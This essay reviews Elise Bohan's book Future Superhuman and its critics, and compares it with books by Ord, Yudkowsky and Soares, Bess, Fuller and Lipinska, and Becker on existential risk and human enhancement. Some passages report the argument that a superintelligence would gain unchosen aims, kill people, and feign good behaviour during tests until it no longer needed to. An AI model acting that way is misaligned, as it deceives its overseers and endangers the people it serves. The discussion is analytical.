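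### Can transhumanists keep their morals?

Harrington's second argument is that laws and moral rules can't be relied on to protect vulnerable people from these markets, because transhumanists attack the belief those rules rest on. She calls this belief a "humanist anthropology". It holds that human nature has a special standing that limits what anyone may do to people. If people are just "ape-brained meatsacks", she asks, what reason could there be to object to a market in organs, to infanticide, or to engineering the masses to be more docile? Transhumanists appeal to freedom, kindness and dignity, but she thinks they are destroying what makes those values binding.

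Mudford objected to "meatsacks" because it was insulting. Harrington treats the word as a premise, and it is a poor one. A surgeon can call the human spine badly designed without thinking less of the patient, and Bohan wants better brains partly because she thinks it matters whether people survive. Walter (2026), who had already attacked Bohan's claims in a 2022 podcast, makes a similar leap in *What is the PROBLEM with transhumanism?*, arguing that once people think of humans as machines, transhumanism becomes inevitable. But cardiologists routinely think of the heart as a pump, and few conclude that humanity should be replaced.

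One can also condemn most of what Harrington fears without assuming a fixed human nature. Engineering people to be docile would serve their rulers at their own expense. It would also violate what transhumanists call morphological freedom, which Thomas defines as each person's right to modify their body or refuse to. Infanticide kills someone who can suffer and has a life ahead of them. The case against organ markets is less clear, since a right to do as one likes with one's body might seem to include selling a kidney. The objection has to be that poverty makes the seller's consent less than free.

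Bostrom defends a broader idea of dignity that could apply to many possible posthuman beings as well as to humans. If dignity belongs to a being because it can think, feel and choose, altering human biology need not destroy it. He also denies that transhumanists have to abandon humanism, and he opens the same paper by describing transhumanism as an extension of secular humanism and the Enlightenment. Harrington has some scholarly support on this point, however. In the encyclopedia entry *Transhumanism*, Farman (2022) says that the movement questions the figure of the human at the centre of humanism.

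Harrington would probably answer that consent and suffering aren't enough to determine whether someone has been wronged. People engineered before birth to be docile couldn't have refused, and they might be perfectly content afterwards. Saying that someone has wronged them requires a view of what a good life is, and she could argue that such a view amounts to an account of human nature. Newborn babies are also a problem, because they can't consent and some philosophers deny that they are persons yet. Bohan is vulnerable to this objection because she lists "intelligence" among the things a superhuman future should preserve, and babies and some disabled people have less of it than others. Thomas warns that the idea of enhancement encourages ranking people in this way, which can lead to exclusion and discrimination.

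I think the reply survives, but it needs more than consent and the absence of pain.

It has to include an interest in directing one's own life. An altered human could have that interest as much as anyone alive today, so the reply still doesn't depend on keeping human nature fixed.

Harrington's two arguments are also hard to reconcile. If nearly every woman in the developed world has been a transhumanist for decades, transhumanism should have weakened the old morals by now. Yet infanticide is still a crime, and almost every country bans the sale of organs. Harrington could say that societies still hold inherited beliefs they will eventually lose, but she doesn't indicate how long that should take. If that isn't the explanation, her definition is too broad, and using the Pill never committed anyone to the worldview she fears.

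Bohan's essay argues that contraception, abortion and the medical transition of children are "symptoms, not drivers" of something larger that nobody really chose, "the rise of the machines". Unlike Bostrom, she doesn't try to show that transhumanists can keep their morals. She supports helping women who want to be mothers, and would gladly work towards a more embodied and connected life if history could be paused, but she thinks there is no time. She also complains that Harrington is vague about what people should do and how it would work on a large scale.

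That complaint has some merit. In her opening remarks, Harrington admits that she doesn't think "we can put this back in its box", and recommends keeping a humanist anthropology and defending people without power. She is more specific in her essay for Public Discourse, where she proposes a return to marriage as a basis for solidarity, some single-sex social spaces and a rejection of the Pill. None of these seems likely to slow the development of AI.

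But Bohan's forecast doesn't resolve the question about class. If the machines are coming whatever anyone does, it matters even more who owns them and who benefits. The essay is also much less hopeful than the book. It ends with lines from Philip Larkin's poem "Going, Going", including "I just think it will happen, soon", which predicts the change without giving a reason to want it.

### What other publications took from Harrington

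Harrington's remarks soon reached readers who had not attended the debate. A short item in the American conservative magazine National Review called her definition "crystal clear" and quoted it along with her claim about the Pill, but left out markets and class. The P2P Foundation's wiki emphasized class in its title, reproducing her remarks as *Mary Harrington's Class Analysis of Transhumanism*.

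MercatorNet's *Are you just an 'ape-brained meatsack' in desperate need* covered Harrington's arguments about markets and humanism, then added others that are not in her published remarks. It said that transhumanists want to redefine human life, and that this explains why transhumanism is so compatible with transgenderism, homosexuality and the redefinition of marriage. It also said that nearly all transhumanists are atheists, and that this makes their philosophy incompatible with traditional Judaeo-Christian beliefs. BioEdge's *Are we already living in a transhumanist reality?* shares much of MercatorNet's wording but omits the passages on gender and religion.

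Harrington has made a similar argument about gender. She asked The Daily Signal why people who accept that technology can "upgrade normal" in women's fertility should not also accept remodelling bodies to match an inner identity. MercatorNet added the claims about marriage and atheism, which do little to strengthen her case. A Christian and an atheist can both object to a trade in poor people's organs, and many transhumanists' lack of religion does not affect what a cure for ageing would cost. The market argument can be made without any of these claims. The left-wing writer Sophie Lewis, for example, told The Good Robot that birth control and IVF can never liberate women under capitalism, while rejecting the idea that the human species was ever pure.

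## How the book compares with other popular books on risk and enhancement

The publications that discussed Harrington's remarks mostly focused on transhumanism in general and said little about Bohan's book. A few reviewers and readers compared the book with other well-known books and authors, usually in a line or two.

Rob Brooks's endorsement on Booktopia says Bohan could be "the next big non-fiction star" and places her alongside Yuval Noah Harari, Carl Sagan and Elizabeth Kolbert. He is praising her voice and predicting a large readership, not suggesting that these authors share her conclusions. *The End Is Only the Beginning*, an essay on the transhumanist movement in The American Scholar, calls Harari's *Homo Deus* "a skeptical survey of transhumanist aspirations". Kolbert's *Under a White Sky* is about attempts to engineer nature that create new problems requiring more engineering.

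Hostile reviewers prefer to compare the book with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which the drug soma keeps everybody content. Bohan invited this comparison by writing, as Mudford points out, that people "need a gram of soma" to get through the transition. By soma she means virtual entertainment and machine companions. Mudford finds the future this transition leads to so disturbing that people might need the soma indefinitely.

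Bohan's plan lacks the worst features of Huxley's world, where the state breeds people for fixed castes and trains them to like their place. But soma conflicts with the rest of her argument, because people absorbed in pleasant virtual lives are unlikely to monitor the companies building the machines. In *Make Way for the Superhumans*, a review of another book on enhancement, Moody (2016) gives a better reason to bring up Huxley, arguing that the subtlest threats to the future often come from an age's highest ideals.

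On Goodreads, a reader writing in Dutch imagines Steven Pinker and Joe Rogan meeting in Ray Kurzweil's fever dream, and complains that Bohan says nothing new. Kurzweil, an inventor, is a leading popular writer on transhumanism. According to an essay in The American Scholar, in 2005 he was taking 250 supplements a day to stay alive until medicine could reverse ageing, which he expected in the 2010s. The essay also quotes Bostrom's remark that "two decades is a sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change". Bohan's own forecast of a "couple of decades" fitted that pattern until she came to fear that AI would arrive much sooner. The reader's complaint is fair about the technologies, which are largely those Kurzweil promotes, but he mainly promises a wonderful future, while Bohan argues for them by warning that the alternative is extinction.

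### Five books on the same problems

It is more useful to compare Future Superhuman with five books about what threatens humanity and whether people should change themselves, though these reviewers did not make that comparison.

The book closest to Bohan's is *The Precipice* (2020) by Toby Ord, a philosopher who also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, but he said in a Future of Life Institute interview about the book that he was "really optimistic" about the future if people survive these risks.

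Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mean the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) almost literally. "It" is superintelligence, AI that outdoes people at nearly every mental task. They argue that because developers train such systems instead of writing their goals line by line, a superintelligence would end up with aims nobody chose and would kill people while pursuing them. They want governments to agree to stop anyone from building one.

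*Our Grandchildren Redesigned* (2015), by Michael Bess, a historian like Bohan, is mainly about changes to human bodies and brains. Bess expects drugs, implants and genetic changes to bring much longer lives and sharper minds, but fears that society is unprepared for the divisions they could cause. Clegg, in *Make Way for Super Humans* (2016), describes the "insidious" way enhancement arrives through medicine and so attracts less suspicion. Bohan expects the same gradual acceptance and finds it encouraging.

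In *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), the sociologist Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska worry about too much caution. They expect the old contest between left and right to give way to one between "precautionary" people, who want to avoid harm, and "proactionary" people, who see risk as an opportunity. Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in physics, takes the opposite side in *More Everything Forever* (2025). According to StarTalk's *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*, he examines predictions by billionaires and futurists that they will build space empires, conquer death and upload human consciousness.

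| Author | Main danger | Remedy | Must humans survive as humans? | Who should decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohan | Palaeolithic brains in charge of powerful technology | Enhanced people and wiser machines | No | Technologists before politicians, and later perhaps AI |
| Ord | Power that grows faster than wisdom | Safety first, then reflection | Not forever | Humanity as a whole, after long debate |
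| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superhuman AI | An international halt | They must survive, but could change | Governments, by treaty |
| Bess | A society unprepared for enhancement | Preparation and restraint | He worries about going too far | Citizens |
| Fuller and Lipinska | Excessive caution | Experiments, with compensation for harm | No | Risk-takers, with support from the state |
| Becker | Technology billionaires and their plans | Regulation, taxes and social reform | He rejects the posthuman future | Elected governments |

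### Safety first or transformation first?

Ord and Bohan largely agree about what is wrong, but they disagree about the order in which things should happen. The American Scholar quotes Ord's view that humanity lacks the "maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover. He also thinks that reaching our full potential would probably involve "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today", and says he loves humanity for its capacity to flourish, not because we are *Homo sapiens*.

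*What is existential security*, a commentary on Ord's book, sets out his three phases for humanity. The first is to reach existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low", by escaping the immediate dangers and then building lasting safeguards. The second is the Long Reflection, in which people take their time to work out what kind of future would be best. The third is to achieve that future, which The New York Review of Books notes might include settling whole galaxies and exploring new "modes of thought". Ord sees no reason to hurry towards this last phase. The expansion of the universe puts some galaxies out of reach every year, but he calculates that the yearly loss is only about one part in five billion.

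Bohan moves the transformation into the first phase of Ord's plan. She could object that Ord expects a short-sighted species to make itself safe with the same brains that put it in danger. He sees humanity as more like a reckless adolescent who can still grow up. History gives him some support. Without altering anyone's brain, governments eradicated smallpox and cut the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But 12,000 warheads could still destroy a civilisation, and a few decades of progress don't prove that people can keep the danger low for centuries, as Ord's plan requires.

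The New York Review of Books also finds Ord's case for caring about the distant future incomplete. Bohan depends less on that case because she hopes longer lives will give people a selfish reason to care. But this incentive would come only with life-extending treatment, so it can't help anyone through the dangerous years beforehand.

A larger problem with Bohan's order is that a transformation may be irreversible. If the new minds had bad values, the old ones might no longer be able to correct them. Ord's order avoids this by putting the thinking first, but it assumes that people can hold back long enough. If powerful AI arrives before the Long Reflection has begun, somebody will already have made the most important choice.

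Yudkowsky and Soares's whole policy on superintelligence is to hold back. But they have favoured making humans more intelligent so that better researchers could work on AI safety. They differ from Bohan over which minds to improve first. Yudkowsky's warning that we get only one try doesn't deter her, but he and Soares conclude from it that nobody should try to build superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

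### What each would do with a risky AI that could help the climate

Suppose a company has an AI that could design a much cheaper way to cut emissions, but nobody can tell whether the AI's goals match what people want. None of these authors discusses this exact case, but their books suggest what they would advise.

Bohan would probably use a more capable mind, starting with advice that people could check. She has a low opinion of unaided humans, so she would see turning it down as the greater risk.

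Ord would almost certainly refuse until the builders could show that it was safe. He estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. Climate change could do terrible harm without ending humanity's prospects, but if those prospects were all that mattered, it would make no sense to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk by accepting a larger one. Even if the AI also removed every other existential risk in Ord's total, the most it could save would be

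1/6 − 1/10 = 1/15, or about 7 per cent.

An AI more likely than that to cause a catastrophe would not be worth the risk. Ord's figures are rough judgements, but his estimate for AI is a hundred times his estimate for climate change, so the figures could be far off and AI would still be the greater risk.

Much of the disagreement between Bohan and Ord about haste depends on how high the yearly risk of catastrophe is without AI. Someone who thinks that unaided humans are close to doomed has more reason to hurry. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, catastrophe within a century would be more likely than not, and even a dangerous AI might improve the odds. Waiting ten years for a safer one would mean accepting a risk of nearly 10 per cent in the meantime. If the risk were 1 in 15 per century, the same wait would carry a risk of about 0.7 per cent, so a small gain in safety would justify it.

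Bohan could add that refusing this AI would not stop a rival from building another. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that, which is why they want a treaty that binds everyone. They would shut the system down even if it passed tests, because a clever AI with bad aims would have every reason to behave well until it no longer needed to. They could still support narrower programs for designing batteries or solar cells.

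Bess writes mostly about biotechnology, but his approach suggests moving slowly enough for the public to have a say. Fuller and Lipinska would be more inclined to try the AI, learn from the results and compensate anyone it harmed. Fuller might see less need for its help, though. In Breakthrough Institute's *The Proactionary Principle*, he jokes that if a model predicts the end of the world in 50 years, the model will be gone in 25. That is a weak reason to relax, since a better model could just as easily show a greater danger.

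Becker would say that the company had misunderstood the problem. He thinks humanity's greatest problems are social and that more intelligence is unlikely to solve them. Mudford makes a similar objection to AI as an adviser.

### Fuller and the disagreements among transhumanists

Fuller (2023) also reviewed Bohan's book for the journal *Prometheus* that November, in *Elise Bohan, Future Superhuman*. He had set out his own form of transhumanism years earlier, and it supports some of her conclusions and undermines others.

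In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, Fuller argues that failing to change in a changing world is "itself a formula for species extinction". Bohan agrees, but Fuller also criticises transhumanists who present speculative treatments as a small step beyond routine medicine, because this makes them seem to be hiding the risks. Bohan is open about the dangers of AI, but her comparisons with IVF and antibiotics invite the same suspicion. Fuller would rather admit that people will get hurt and promote the cause as a matter of courage.

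Fuller gives the state a much larger role than Bohan does, and traces his outlook to the reformers who built the British and American welfare states. David and Meredith, in *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*, explain that Fuller and Lipinska's book replaces protection from harm with an equal "right to enhance" and rejects the idea that markets are enough. The reviewers doubt that people with very unequal information could make good decisions about experiments in enhancement. Fuller himself worries about what will happen to people who choose to remain unenhanced.

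Fuller and Lipinska are also far bolder than Bohan about eugenics. They have a chapter called "Recovering the Science of Eugenics" and describe the original eugenics project as a "coming of age" for humanity. Fuller's programme therefore offers fairer access than Bohan's, but the power it might give the state over reproduction is more alarming.

The proactionary principle has a serious flaw when survival is at stake, because it relies on compensating people for mistakes and extinction would leave nobody to compensate. The philosopher Robert Frodeman makes a similar point about Fuller's later book *Nietzschean Meditations* in *Blank and Pitiless* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2020). He writes that past gambles with technology harmed many people, but since the atom bomb a gamble could destroy everyone. Bohan agrees about the scale of the danger, so she can't simply adopt Fuller's enthusiasm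 for risk.

Fuller has a quick answer to Mudford's question about whether a takeover by AI would really save humanity. He rejects what he calls the "cishuman" view, that only someone born a member of *Homo sapiens* can count as human. If he is right, digital successors could be human and humanity would have survived, but changing the definition would not help the people they replace.

Bohan, Fuller and Sandberg discussed these matters at a FUTURES Podcast event at Kings Place in London on 16 February 2023. The announcement, *Our Superhuman Future*, said transhumanists believe that merging with technology is "the only way for humanity to survive". That is Bohan's position, but the other two speakers are better known for different arguments. Sandberg has defended a right to modify one's own body, and The American Scholar quotes him as saying that if he wants green skin, "it is my own problem".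 According to Frodeman, Fuller wants humans to become godlike and would be satisfied with either longer lives or a move into computers. The announcement lists morphological freedom, personhood and existential risk among the topics but does not indicate who took which side.

Bohan's reason is the hardest of the three to reconcile with a right to refuse. If unenhanced brains really are a threat to the species, everyone who keeps one endangers everyone else, which isn't true of someone who decides not to have green skin.

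### Becker's attack and a transhumanist's reply

In *The penalty of Adams* (2026), Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, defends transhumanism against Becker and the critic Adam Kirsch, who wrote *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023). Ćirković does not discuss Bohan, but several of his arguments could help her.

Ćirković accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligent AI impossible while demanding regulation to prevent it, but the two positions are compatible. Someone can think a perpetual motion machine is impossible and still object to a company spending pensioners' savings on one. Becker's claim of impossibility is weaker, and looks much harder to defend in late 2026 than it did when his book appeared. Ćirković is also right to press Becker for an alternative, because Becker answers "I don't know" to his own question about what people should hope for if not an immortal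 future in space.

Ćirković answers Becker's claim that social problems need social solutions by citing the novelist Ursula Le Guin, who defined technology as "the active human interface with the material world". By this definition, laws and institutions may also count as technology. But the reply does little to help Bohan, because if a treaty is a technology, people could have all the technology they need to survive without an implant or a superhuman machine.

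Kirsch charges that transhumanists and the most radical environmentalists both accept a world without us. Ćirković answers that new forms of life need not wipe out old ones. Bacteria survived the arrival of more complex cells, and birds flourished alongside mammals. He dismisses much of the fear of AI, including Yudkowsky and Soares's, as a misunderstanding of evolution. This is his least convincing argument, because other species did die out when more capable rivals competed for the same land or food, and an AI might use the energy and materials that people depend on. Bohan can't rely on it anyway, since she says that posthuman life might supersede us.

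Ćirković's best argument concerns Kirsch's hope that humanity can carry on as it is. He asks what a liberal society of unenhanced people would do about a fanatic armed with weapons that already exist. He refers to *Unfit for the Future* (2012), in which the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue for improving people's morals by biological means. The argument is very close to Bohan's case against human custodians. But a fanatic is unlikely to volunteer for moral improvement, and greater intelligence alone would make him more dangerous. To protect everyone else, a government would have to force the treatment on him or watch him closely, and it could watch him without enhancing anybody.
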